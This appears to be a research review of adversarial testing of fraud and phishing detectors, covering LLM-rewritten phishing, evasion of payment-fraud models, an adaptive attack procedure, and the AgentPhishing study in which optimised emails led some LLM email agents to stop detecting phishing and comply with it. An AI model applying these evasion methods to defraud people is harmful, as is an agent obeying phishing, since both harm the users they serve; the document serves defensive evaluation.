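A language model can change a phishing email's vocabulary, tone and structure all at once, without leaving odd spellings or irrelevant padding. Such rewording lowered the accuracy of every filter that Afane and colleagues tested, including Gmail's. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) call the drop substantial in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. Style may partly explain it, because the rewritten emails were closer to legitimate business mail in their use of parts of speech, range of vocabulary and sentence lengths, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of 56 papers on phishing written by language models.

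Chen and colleagues also ran their own benchmark of ten detectors. Five came from academic research. The other five, which they call industrial, were publicly available tools, including the open-source filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. The benchmark did not include any large mail provider's filter.

They scored each detector by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on messages written by language models than on messages written by people. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the two groups of messages came from different collections and differed in more than authorship, so this comparison can't show that language models caused the drop.

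#### Holding the message fixed

Two further comparisons in the benchmark avoid that problem. For one, Chen and colleagues rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways: by swapping words for synonyms, by following fixed rules, and by letting a language model rewrite fairly freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent. They took the third method from Afane and colleagues. Since the source messages were identical, differences in the results must come from the rewriting.

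| Detector | MCC after synonym swaps | MCC after free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The detectors that had done best did worse on freely rewritten messages, and ScamLLM did no better than guessing. SpamAssassin, however, did better on them. The ranking of rewriting methods depends on the filter, so a tester who tries only one method may choose one that the filter being tested handles well. The published scores compare the methods with one another, not with the 1,600 original messages, so they don't give an evasion rate.

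Chen and colleagues then compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with the ones they caught. The missed messages were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention logging in or an account, 32 to 39 points less likely to ask for information, and about 15 points less likely to express urgency. Direct instructions to visit a page were about equally common in both groups.

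Chen and colleagues interpret this as phishing that keeps its purpose but loses its obvious signs. That is probably true of many of the messages, since a link can still lead to a page that asks for the password. But they don't report checking whether the rewritten messages would still work as phishing, so some of the misses may not be valid evasions.

#### Changing only the generator

In the other matched comparison, the researchers kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing emails, using DeepSeek, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Ministral. The models wrote noticeably different emails. Gemini directly told the recipient to visit a page in 83.6% of its messages, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.4.

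Detection rates also changed, but in different directions for different detectors. Of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, SecureNet caught 7.4% and XGBoost, a classifier based on writing style, caught 87.8%. Yet the two had almost the same MCC, which also accounts for false alarms, at 0.196 and 0.197. Neither would be of much use in an inbox. SecureNet missed most of the phishing, though its figures imply almost no false alarms if half of the test messages were legitimate. On the same assumption, XGBoost flagged about 72% of legitimate mail.

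SecureNet caught very little of the phishing written by DeepSeek, but its MCC was 0.64 on messages from both Llama and Ministral. Results on one generator are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on others, and attackers can switch generators in minutes.

Rewriting affects legitimate mail too. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score messages for persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority or friendliness. In mail written by people, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages. Most of this difference disappeared in mail written by language models, because the models made both kinds of message more persuasive and often increased the scores of legitimate messages more. Filters that look for persuasive language will therefore become less useful as more people use language models to write ordinary email, even if phishers change nothing.

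#### Language models as the filter

Toth and colleagues tested whether two large language models would classify an email the same way after it was reworded. They took 3,300 emails, most of them from public collections, and had a model write six variants of each, in three lengths and with either famous or invented organisations. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro then classified all 23,100 emails as phishing, spam or valid.

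When given only the subject and body, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid, compared with 33 for Gemini. Gemini labelled 398 valid emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2 points.

A verdict can depend on an email's wording more than the averages suggest. Gemini classified all seven versions correctly for only 60.6% of the emails, and Qwen for 52.9%. Much of the shortfall came from the unclear boundary between spam and valid marketing mail, which matters less for fraud. Qwen also accepted 43 phishing emails as valid in all seven versions, which is more serious for a defender because an attacker wouldn't need to rewrite those emails.

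The labels can also be wrong. Toth and colleagues investigated an email that Gemini kept failing to recognise as phishing and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, mislabelled in a public phishing collection. Testers should read a sample of the misses before attributing them to the filter.

### Training a filter on rewritten scams

One defense against rewritten scams is to train the filter on them, as Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did in *Scam Shield*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 20,000 messages divided evenly among ordinary scams, rewritten scams and legitimate messages. A language model produced the rewritten scams by replacing urgent demands with a calm, professional tone while keeping the core of the scam. The researchers added variety by swapping synonyms, deleting words at random and shuffling sentences.

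| Laboratory model | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 66% | 82% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA with voting | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 28 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. For every 100 scams in the test, the original model missed 27 and raised about 70 false alarms, while the fine-tuned model missed 18 and raised about 10. The fine-tuned model is a far better filter, but its detection rate rose by 9 points, to 82%, and Claude 3 Haiku caught as many scams without fine-tuning. The test collection also included scams that had not been rewritten, so the detection rate for rewritten scams alone may be lower.

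Whether the gain would hold against a different attacker depends on where the test messages came from. Chang and colleagues used a collection that members of the same group had published in 2024, and *Scam Shield* doesn't explain how those messages were rewritten. If the training and test messages were rewritten with similar instructions, the filter may have learned to recognise one rewriting style rather than scams in general. Consistent with this, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each message according to the most similar ones in its training data, reached 86% accuracy on the group's adversarial data, nearly as high as the fine-tuned language model. Such a simple method would probably do worse if the test messages were very different from the training messages.

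The fine-tuned model also reached 88% and 82% accuracy on two public spam collections, so it had learned more than the style of one group. But nobody had rewritten the spam in those collections to avoid detection. A more convincing test would be to train the filter on one model's rewrites and test it on rewrites made by another model or with different instructions, changing one factor at a time as Chen and colleagues did.

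The system with voting caught at least 97% of finance, loan and pet scams but only 73% of romance scams, which often begin with affection and don't mention money. An attacker could begin other scams the same way and ask for money in a later message.

In the voting system, four simple classifiers check each message first, and the language model checks it only if they disagree. This cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds, but it also means that a scam message that gets past all four classifiers never reaches the language model. Voting improved the detection rate on the fixed test set, but nobody tried to write messages that would get past all four.

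### Content tests and delivery tests

Nearly all of these experiments were content tests, in which the researchers gave a classifier the text of a message and recorded how it was classified. The Gmail part of the study by Afane and colleagues was a delivery test, in which the tester sends a message through the real mail system and checks where it ends up. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same message.

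SpamAssassin, for example, scores more than an email's wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewritten email gets 3.2 points for its text. That is below the default threshold of 5.0, so the email passes a content test. In a real delivery, the filter might add 1.3 points because the sending server isn't authorised to use the sender's domain, and 2.5 because the link appears on a blocklist. The total is then 7.0, and the filter marks the email as spam. A content test leaves out this evidence, and Chen and colleagues list the missing production signals among the limits of their benchmark. SpamAssassin's and Rspamd's poor scores on it may reflect those limits more than how either filter performs in normal use.

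A phisher who has taken over a real company's mailbox sends from an authorised server and an address with a good history. A filter that trusts established senders may therefore deliver an email that a content test would have flagged.

Toth and colleagues tried to add some of the missing evidence by giving the language models each email's sender, links and attachment names. Qwen then classified 882 phishing emails as valid, down from 1,190, and Gemini 13, down from 33. These results probably overstate the benefit. A language model had invented much of the added information, under rules that required deceptive domains for phishing and allowed official ones for legitimate mail, so the domains partly revealed which emails were phishing. Real phishers sometimes use hacked websites or well-known file-sharing services, whose domains look legitimate.

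A content test is the right way to find out whether a change in wording affects a particular classifier. It takes few resources and is repeatable, and the tester can hold everything else constant. It can't measure what share of phishing will reach people's inboxes. A delivery test can, but only for the accounts, links and dates in the test, and it doesn't show which part of the system made the decision. As in the tests of text-message filters, a message may also go missing before it reaches the filter under test.

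Testers can get some of the benefits of both by varying the wording and the sender separately. Suppose a tester rewrites 100 phishing emails, then sends the original and rewritten versions to test mailboxes, each from both a long-established account and a new one. The table shows invented results.

| Version | Caught from the established account | Caught from the new account |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 95 |
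| Rewritten | 40 | 90 |

Rewriting gets 40 more emails through from the established account, an evasion rate of 50% if every email that passed before rewriting still passes. It gets only 5 more through from the new account, a rate of about 5%. A tester who used only new accounts would conclude that rewriting hardly matters and would miss the danger from a phisher with a stolen mailbox.

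## Changing transactions to pass payment-fraud models

To get a fraudulent payment past a detector, an attacker has to change how it appears in the bank's data, for example by choosing a different amount, time or device. Much of that data is beyond the attacker's control, so a tester first has to work out which changes a real fraudster could make.

### What a fraudster can change

Payment models combine details of the current payment with the history of the card, customer and merchant. Visa's detector, for example, checks for bursts of payments, unusual merchant locations and odd devices, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025). Banks usually summarize this history as counts, totals and averages over the past hour, day or month.

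*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transaction frequency, merchant category and device data as open to manipulation, and date of birth and account age as fixed. For a thief with stolen card details, the limits are roughly these:

| What the model sees | Can the thief change it? |
|---|---|
| Amount, merchant and time | Yes, but the choice affects the profit |
| Device and internet address | Partly, since matching the cardholder's own takes extra information or malware |
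| Number and total of recent payments | Only by waiting or by making more payments |
| Cardholder's usual spending, age of the account | No |
| Merchant's past fraud | No |

Suppose the thief paid $25 for the card details and wants to buy a $900 phone and resell it for $600, a profit of $575. The detector gives the purchase a score of 88 and blocks anything above 75. The table shows five possible changes, with invented numbers.

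| Change | New score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Account is six years old instead of two months | 70 | Impossible, because the bank keeps that record |
| Phone goes to the cardholder's home | 66 | The payment passes, but the thief doesn't get the phone |
| Thief buys a $60 item and resells it for $40 | 58 | The payment passes, but the profit is only $15 |
| Thief spends $150 on imitating the cardholder's device | 72 | The payment passes, with a profit of $425 |
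| Thief waits a day | 80 | The detector still blocks the payment |

A tester who edited these values in a spreadsheet would count four successes, but only one would be worth much to the thief. If the thief tried to get around the limit on the amount by making ten $60 purchases, each one would add to the card's recent payments and make the next look more suspicious.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso built this reasoning into an attack, much as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam. They tested it on laboratory models trained on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of about 590,000 online payments. The attacker could see the model's score and change three fields: card type, email domain and device type.

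Nearly every attack on one neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The average profit against other models was as low as about $10. These profits depend on the researchers' own estimates of what each change to a transaction would cost, and few real fraudsters would see a model's score.

An operator could make a model immune to this attack by removing the three fields, but Kireev and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Fields that fraudsters can change are often still useful for catching those who don't change them.

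### Keeping altered records valid

Many attacks on payment models produce records that could not exist, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the result depends on when the tester deals with this problem. They used four public datasets:

- CCFD, with 284,807 real card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent
- IEEE-CIS, in which 3.5% of payments are fraudulent
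- Sparkov, with about 1.3 million simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are fraudulent
- Lending Club, with about 1.3 million loans, of which 20% ended in default

Lending Club is a test of credit risk rather than payment fraud. Zeng and colleagues included it because clear rules link its fields and because borrowers control some fields and the lender controls others.

Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees and is common in real fraud detection) and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of several models. Their main experiments were white-box attacks on the neural network, using its gradients, under three protocols. In the first, the attack could change the record without constraints. In the second, they ran the same attack and then discarded the invalid records. In the third, they applied the constraints during the attack by repairing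 the record after each step. They ran the third protocol both with every field open to change and with only the fields that an attacker could plausibly control.

The table shows the average number of valid successes over three runs. A valid success is a record that changed the model's prediction and satisfied the data's rules.

| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and limited fields |
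|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

#### Why filtering hid the Lending Club attacks

The monthly instalment on a loan follows from its amount, interest rate and term. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 and separately raises the instalment to $340, it may fool the model, but the record is invalid because a $9,500 loan on those terms has an instalment of $315.54. An attack that changes each number separately will almost never satisfy the formula by chance, so a filter that removes invalid records discards nearly everything it produces.

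Repairing the record during the attack changes $340 to $315.54, and the attack continues from there. The 3.7 therefore measured how rarely a careless attack produced valid loans, not how well the model would withstand a careful one.

Limiting the fields the attack could change then raised the count further, even though the attacker had fewer options. With every field open, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but only 73% of those records were valid, because the repair corrected the instalment but did not enforce every other rule. With limited fields, it changed almost the same number of predictions, and every record was valid. These figures suggest that changing the fields borrowers control was enough to fool the model, and that leaving the other fields unchanged avoided breaking their rules.

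Zeng and colleagues scored each model by PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Under attack, the neural network's score fell from 0.308 to 0.105, which is close to the worst possible. When 20% of loans default, random guessing scores about 0.20, and ranking every default as safer than every good loan scores about 0.107.

Zeng and colleagues counted any changed prediction toward the 2,832.3, which can include good loans that the model began to flag, so the figure is not an evasion rate. They also limited the size of each change to the input in statistical units rather than money, so a valid, successful attack might still be unprofitable.

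#### Why limiting the fields had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS

On IEEE-CIS, the attack without constraints produced no valid records, mostly because it turned categories such as card type into mixtures. Repairing the categories gave 93.7 valid successes, but limiting which fields the attacker could change cut this to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on fields that fraudsters can't change, such as the payment company's internal risk data.

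Kireev and colleagues defeated a different neural network on the same data by changing just three fields, which makes this explanation doubtful. The results may differ because *FraudBench* allowed each value to move by at most 0.1. The data records a card type as a 1 in the column for that type and a 0 in the others, so a change of 0.1 can't turn a Visa into a Mastercard, and the repair apparently always restored the original type. A real fraudster can use a different card, so the 4.3 is probably too low an estimate of what fraudsters could do.

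#### Models and defences

The choice of protocol also affected which model looked best. In a black-box attack on IEEE-CIS without constraints, the neural network did best and XGBoost did worst, but the order reversed after filtering. Zeng and colleagues did not run the black-box attack with repairs, so the experiment can't show how XGBoost, a type of model many companies use, would hold up against an attacker who keeps the records valid.

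The comparison covers three defences. Adversarial training adds attacked records to the training data, and clipping pulls extreme values back into the usual range. The third defence, an ensemble, is a different model from the neural network, so comparing their scores does not show the same model before and after a defence. The table shows PR-AUC, with repairs and limited fields used wherever the data had rules to enforce.

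| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training worked best on the three datasets with rules, and on Lending Club it undid all the damage from the attack. But the training used the same attack as the test, so a different attack might be more effective. Clipping extreme values made the model worse on two of those datasets, perhaps because such values are signs of fraud.

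The CCFD row is weak evidence because each run tested on only about ten fraudulent payments. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that. The scores also varied widely between runs.

All of these were laboratory models trained on public data, and the experiments did not involve any bank's live system.

### Rehearsing against a substitute detector

The closest published test to a real bank dates from 2020. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues used real online transfers from a banking group. The data contained no known fraud, so bank experts helped them design synthetic frauds. The researchers attacked six detectors offline, including Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time.

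The attacker in this study has taken over a customer's account and controls only the amount and timing of each transfer. The attacker tests each transfer on a substitute detector trained on other bank data and sends only those that pass. Because the attacker starts with a real transfer and calculates how it would change the customer's totals and averages, this method avoids creating impossible records.

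In the black-box attack, the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector but had an older set of the bank's transactions and a month of the victim's history. In the gray-box attack, the attacker also knew how the detector summarised that history. The three attack strategies ranged from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to 5 transfers of €15,000.

| Detector | Synthetic frauds caught without the attack | Transfers that passed, black-box | Transfers that passed, gray-box | Victims whose attack the bank detected, black-box |
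|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% | 52–65% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80–87% | 73–93% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54–84% | 64–90% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% | 85–93% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 98–100% | 100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 75–95% | Not tested | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues define the evasion rate as the share of the attacker's transfers that passed the detector, so it includes frauds that the detector might have missed anyway. This is especially a problem for Banksealer, whose high rate is evidence of a weak detector more than of a clever attack. The researchers kept the bank's own settings, under which Banksealer mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious, and it missed 88.5% of the synthetic frauds before anyone tried to evade it. The attack had a clearer effect on the random forest, a model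 that combines many decision trees. The forest missed under 4% of ordinary frauds but at least 60% of the black-box attacker's transfers.

Even so, the random forest would have been risky to attack. An attacker who sends several transfers from one account needs all of them to pass, and the detector caught the attack on at least 68% of victims. A tester who reported only the rate per transfer would understate the attacker's risk.

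Knowing how the bank summarised the history gave the attacker little consistent advantage. With complete knowledge, the attacker got every submitted transfer through, but only by using an exact copy of the detector and withholding any transfer that it would flag. Against the random forest, the fully informed attacker using €15,000 transfers withheld about two-thirds of them and so stole €7.7 million, less than the €8.1 million taken by the black-box attacker.

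Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals could easily carry out the attack. It would require a bank's transaction data, which is hard to get, and probably malware on each victim's device to read the account history.

### Learning from accepted and blocked payments

An attacker without any such data can learn by submitting payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The program chose values for the fields it controlled, submitted the payment and received only the detector's decision to accept or reject it. It had no access to the detector's internal weights or, in the most realistic setting, to the history of the card or merchant.

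The researchers tested two laboratory detectors, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared the program with simpler attacks that imitated a sample of genuine payments. The table gives the average success rate over all attempts up to that point.

| Detector and data | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated payments, history unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
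| Neural network, simulated payments, history unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Random forest, CCFD, a quarter of fields controlled | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Neural network, CCFD, a quarter of fields controlled | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The two detectors caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 81–82% on the simulated data and 90–91% on CCFD, so a standard test would not have shown how much weaker the neural network was against the attacker. The random forest did well on simulated payments when the attacker couldn't see the history. After 4,000 attempts, the attacker's success rate was only 28%, compared with the 18% of ordinary frauds that the random forest missed anyway.

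Few thieves could make that many attempts. At a 24% success rate, 228 of the first 300 payments are blocked, and the thief may lose a card each time. The program also earned the same reward for any accepted payment, regardless of the amount, so some of its successes might have been too small to be worth stealing.

On CCFD, Lunghi and colleagues had to choose the attacker's fields at random because the published data hides what most fields mean. They say the attack would need further work before it could threaten a real system, for example to handle categories and limits on how often someone can pay.

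### Transfer between payment models

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether frauds altered to evade one payment model would also evade another. They had white-box access to a logistic regression model trained on CCFD and used its gradient to alter frauds it had caught. The model's detection rate fell from 92% to 56%, meaning that about 39% of the frauds it had caught now evaded it. They then gave the 36 altered records that evaded the first model to a random forest whose details the attack had not used, and it missed 34 of them (94%).

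The 94% applies only to records that had already fooled the first model. Both models were also trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier. Carminati and colleagues ran a similar experiment on bank transfers. Their gradient attack fooled their own neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records fooled a random forest trained on the same data. High transfer between payment models is therefore possible but far from certain.

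Neither experiment required the altered records to correspond to real payments. CCFD's publishers protected customers' privacy by replacing 28 of its 30 fields with mathematical mixtures of the originals. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the attack moved all 28 mixtures by about 2.2 units and lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. A thief can pay a slightly smaller amount, but nobody can tell whether any real purchase would produce the other 28 values. The result therefore shows that the models share a weakness, but not that a fraudster could exploit it.

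### Tests on live bank systems

Some companies attack banks' live fraud controls to test them. Neovera's *Fraud Red Team* advertises controlled attacks with real accounts and transactions, and the company explains each successful attack to the client. Staff from Capital One and the credit union NC SECU joined a discussion of such tests in Neovera's *How FI's Use Fraud Red Team to Test Fraud Controls in Production*. Another security company, HiddenLayer, describes a red-team evaluation of the transaction-fraud models of an unnamed financial company with more than 50 million users.

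No evasion rates from these tests appear to be public. The companies also sell the service, so their descriptions are evidence that live testing happens, but not of how well banks do. More detailed accounts of bank red teams tend to cover network break-ins rather than attempts to get a fraudulent payment past a model. American Banker's *FirstBank hired hackers to breach its systems. It took three years* is one example.

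*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) identified confidentiality as a significant obstacle to sharing results and found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors. Banks have good reason to hide the attack methods that worked, but they could still publish how many attempts passed, for which type of fraud and at what false alarm rate, without helping criminals much.

Outsiders have only industry-wide totals. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, preventing £1.68 billion and losing £703.4 million. The 70p figure resembles a detection rate weighted by money, but it combines many banks and controls. It also doesn't include the cost of false alarms or show which frauds got through because attackers had adapted to the detector.

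### Payments that customers send themselves

The 70p figure also leaves out scams in which the fraudster persuades customers to make the payment themselves. UK customers lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, in 248,070 cases, and losses rose by 19% in a year. In these scams the real customer logs in from their own phone, so the fraudster doesn't have to imitate the customer's device, location and habits, which a card thief struggles to do. The fraudster only has to supply an account and persuade the customer to pay a certain amount into it.

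UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, customers mean to pay someone legitimate, such as their solicitor, but send the money to a criminal's account. Checking that the account holder's name matches the intended recipient's can help here. In malicious payee scams, such as fake investments, the customer pays the person or company they meant to pay, so the name matches. Losses from malicious payee scams rose by 35% to £437 million, about three-quarters of the total.

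Customers who trust a scammer are likely to ignore warnings. Many of these scams begin with small payments, which makes the larger ones harder to detect. Suppose a victim sends £100, £250, £600, £1,500 and then £4,000 to a fake investment company. A £4,000 payment to a new recipient might look suspicious. But by the fifth payment, the recipient is familiar, and the amount is less than three times the previous one.

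A red team can't easily reproduce a scam payment by moving money between its own accounts, because it has no deceived customer with years of normal spending. A bank can instead replay confirmed scams through its detector in order, using only the information it had at the time of each payment. The most recent data is the least reliable for this, since victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what happened. Until they report the scam, the bank treats their payments as legitimate and counts any that the detector flags as false alarms.

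The tester also has to choose what to count. If the detector flags only the £4,000 payment, it catches one of the five payments (20%) and the only scam (100%). If the customer heeds the warning, the flag saves £4,000 of the £6,450 (62%).

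## Letting the attack learn from the detector

In most of the tests on rewritten calls and emails, the attacker got only one attempt per message. A real fraudster whose message fails can change it and try again, and an adaptive test lets the test attacker do the same. Adaptive tests are harder to run than fixed ones because the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the detector.

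### The procedure

The tester decides the rules before the first attempt, then repeats steps 3 to 6 until the stopping rule applies.

1. Freeze the detector. Record its version, threshold and settings, and keep them the same throughout. If the target is a product that its maker can update at any time, resend a few identical messages every day. A change in their verdicts suggests that the detector has changed, and the tester should not pool results from before and after.
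2. Set the query budget. Every attempt counts, including failures. A budget that is too small makes any detector look strong, and the sign of this is a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out.
3. Propose a change, using what the earlier attempts revealed. Attackers often get stuck on one idea, in which case their attempts all look alike and progress stops early. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, keeps an archive of past attempts grouped by strategy so that the search explores different ones.
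4. Check that the changed item would still work as a fraud. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an automatic rewriter got nearly every attack past two detectors of malicious instructions to language models, but only about one in six still worked. This check belongs inside the loop, as the *FraudBench* protocols showed for payments.
5. Query the detector from the same starting state each time, and give the attacker only the feedback that the threat model allows. A mailbox that has just received twenty failed attempts may treat the next one more harshly. If a message fails from a used account but passes from a new one, the account's history has affected the test.
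6. Keep the change if it helps. When the tester scores each version on only a few messages, the attacker will sometimes keep one that was merely lucky, and its score will drop when the tester runs it again.
7. Stop by the rule set in advance, such as the first valid pass or the end of the budget. A tester who continues until the result looks interesting can make almost any detector look weak. Unexplained differences in the number of attempts against different detectors are a warning sign.
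8. Confirm the result on fresh items. Use the winning method to produce new messages, and send each one once. If far fewer pass, the attack had fitted itself to particular messages or to chance.
9. Repair the detector, measure its false alarm rate again, and start a new attack on the repaired version.

### AgentPhishing

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) ran most of this loop against email agents, which are language models that read a user's mail and act on it. They tested the agents in a simulated inbox and did not test deployed mail filters. Each agent saw one email at a time and chose an action. If the email was phishing, reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing counted as detecting it, while clicking a link, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as complying with it. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so nobody observed a completed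 theft.

The attack did not polish individual emails. It improved a set of written instructions from which one language model generated whole batches of them, some phishing and some legitimate. In each of 25 rounds, a second model saw how the target agent had done so far and made one limited edit to the instructions. The edited version replaced the old one only if it raised this score:

*J* = 0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.3*C* + 0.2(1 − *F*₁)

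Here *D* is the detection rate, *C* is the share of phishing emails the agent complied with, and *F*₁ combines the detection rate with precision. A perfect agent scores 0, and one that fails completely scores 1. Half the weight is on evasion, so an attack can score fairly well by evading detection even if the agent never does what the email asks.

Before each scored batch, a judge model rated a trial batch for plausibility, coherence, naturalness and the absence of unrealistic tricks. If the average rating was below 0.70 out of 1, the program rejected the edit. This limited the attack to persuasion and excluded emails that tried to override the agent's instructions. But a trial batch could pass with a few absurd emails in it, and the judge didn't rate the emails in the scored batch. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the edits and judged the emails, so it may have rated its own style too highly.

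All six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from public collections and complied with none. Many of those emails were about twenty years old. The table shows how the agents did on emails written from the original instructions and from the best instructions found against each agent.

| Agent | Detection, original | Detection, optimised | Compliance, original | Compliance, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
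| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

#### How much a dozen emails can show

Each batch had 20 emails, about a dozen of them phishing. Qwen's fall from 91.7% to 0% therefore means it caught 11 of 12 phishing emails before and none of 12 after. Luck can't explain a drop that large, but Qwen's true detection rate after the drop could still be as high as about 26%. The emails were also somewhat repetitive. By the researchers' measure, those from the Qwen attack were the most alike, and only just within the limit on similarity set in advance.

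A larger problem is that Tan and colleagues take the optimised rates from the same results the program used to choose the winning round. Each round used new emails, but they report no separate test to confirm the winner's rates. Suppose an agent catches 80% of phishing emails on average and the attack never improves. Over 25 rounds of 12 phishing emails each, there is an 85% chance that the agent will catch 7 or fewer in at least one round. Reporting only that round would make a useless attack look effective. A lucky round also sets a score that later, better instructions may fail to beat, which might be why every winner came between rounds 7 and 13.

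The transfer tests provide some of the missing confirmation, because the program had not selected these attacks for their effect on the agent being tested. Against the attack optimised on Grok, Qwen caught only 16.7% of the phishing emails and complied with 58.3%. Against the one optimised on GPT-5.4, it caught 33.3%. Qwen's weakness is therefore real, even if the 0% is a little too low.

#### The agents that changed little

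Gemini caught every phishing email from the attack optimised on it but only 63.6% of those from the attack optimised on Qwen, so the search against Gemini had missed a weakness. The researchers also wrote a universal attack, based on the kinds of persuasion that were associated with success across all six agents. It scored 0.25 against Gemini and 0.64 against GPT-5.4, while the attacks optimised on those agents scored 0.06 and 0.41 against them. Only Claude Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email from all six optimised attacks.

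Archiving counts as detection, so an agent that archived all its mail would have a detection rate of 100%. The published scores imply that Gemini, in its winning round, put all 20 emails into the four "safe" categories, including 9 legitimate ones. Sonnet did the same with nearly all of its legitimate emails. Archiving a routine notice is often sensible, but when agents use these categories so freely, a high detection rate is poor evidence that they can recognise phishing. The compliance rates are more informative, because an agent can't do well on them by putting every message in a "safe" category, although it can by refusing everything.

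The researchers also ran the attacks on nine further agents. Four of them, all small or older models, caught fewer than 10% of the universal attack's phishing emails and complied with 45% to 91%. The other five caught at least 10 of the 11. GPT-5.6 caught all 11 but also reported 5 of the 9 legitimate emails. The tables for these nine agents don't include emails from the original instructions, so readers can't tell how much of the failure the optimisation caused.

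Emails were more likely to get past the agents when they presented the request as part of work already under way, and less likely when they relied on urgency. When the researchers rewrote the universal attack to use authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini caught every email. A test set full of urgent threats would therefore make these agents look safer than they are.

### How the budget changes the result

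An attacker who may try again needs only one success. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of evading the detector, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of evading it at least once. That chance is about 50% after 35 attempts and 95% after 149. A detector that stops 98% of single attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can make a few hundred.

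But attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, resending that message doesn't improve the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from failures should do better than the formula predicts. Some items are also harder to get past the detector than others. The table compares two invented sets of scams. In the even set, every scam has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt. In the uneven set, a tenth of the scams have a 20% chance and the rest can never pass.

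| Attempts per scam | Even set, share with at least one pass | Uneven set, share with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
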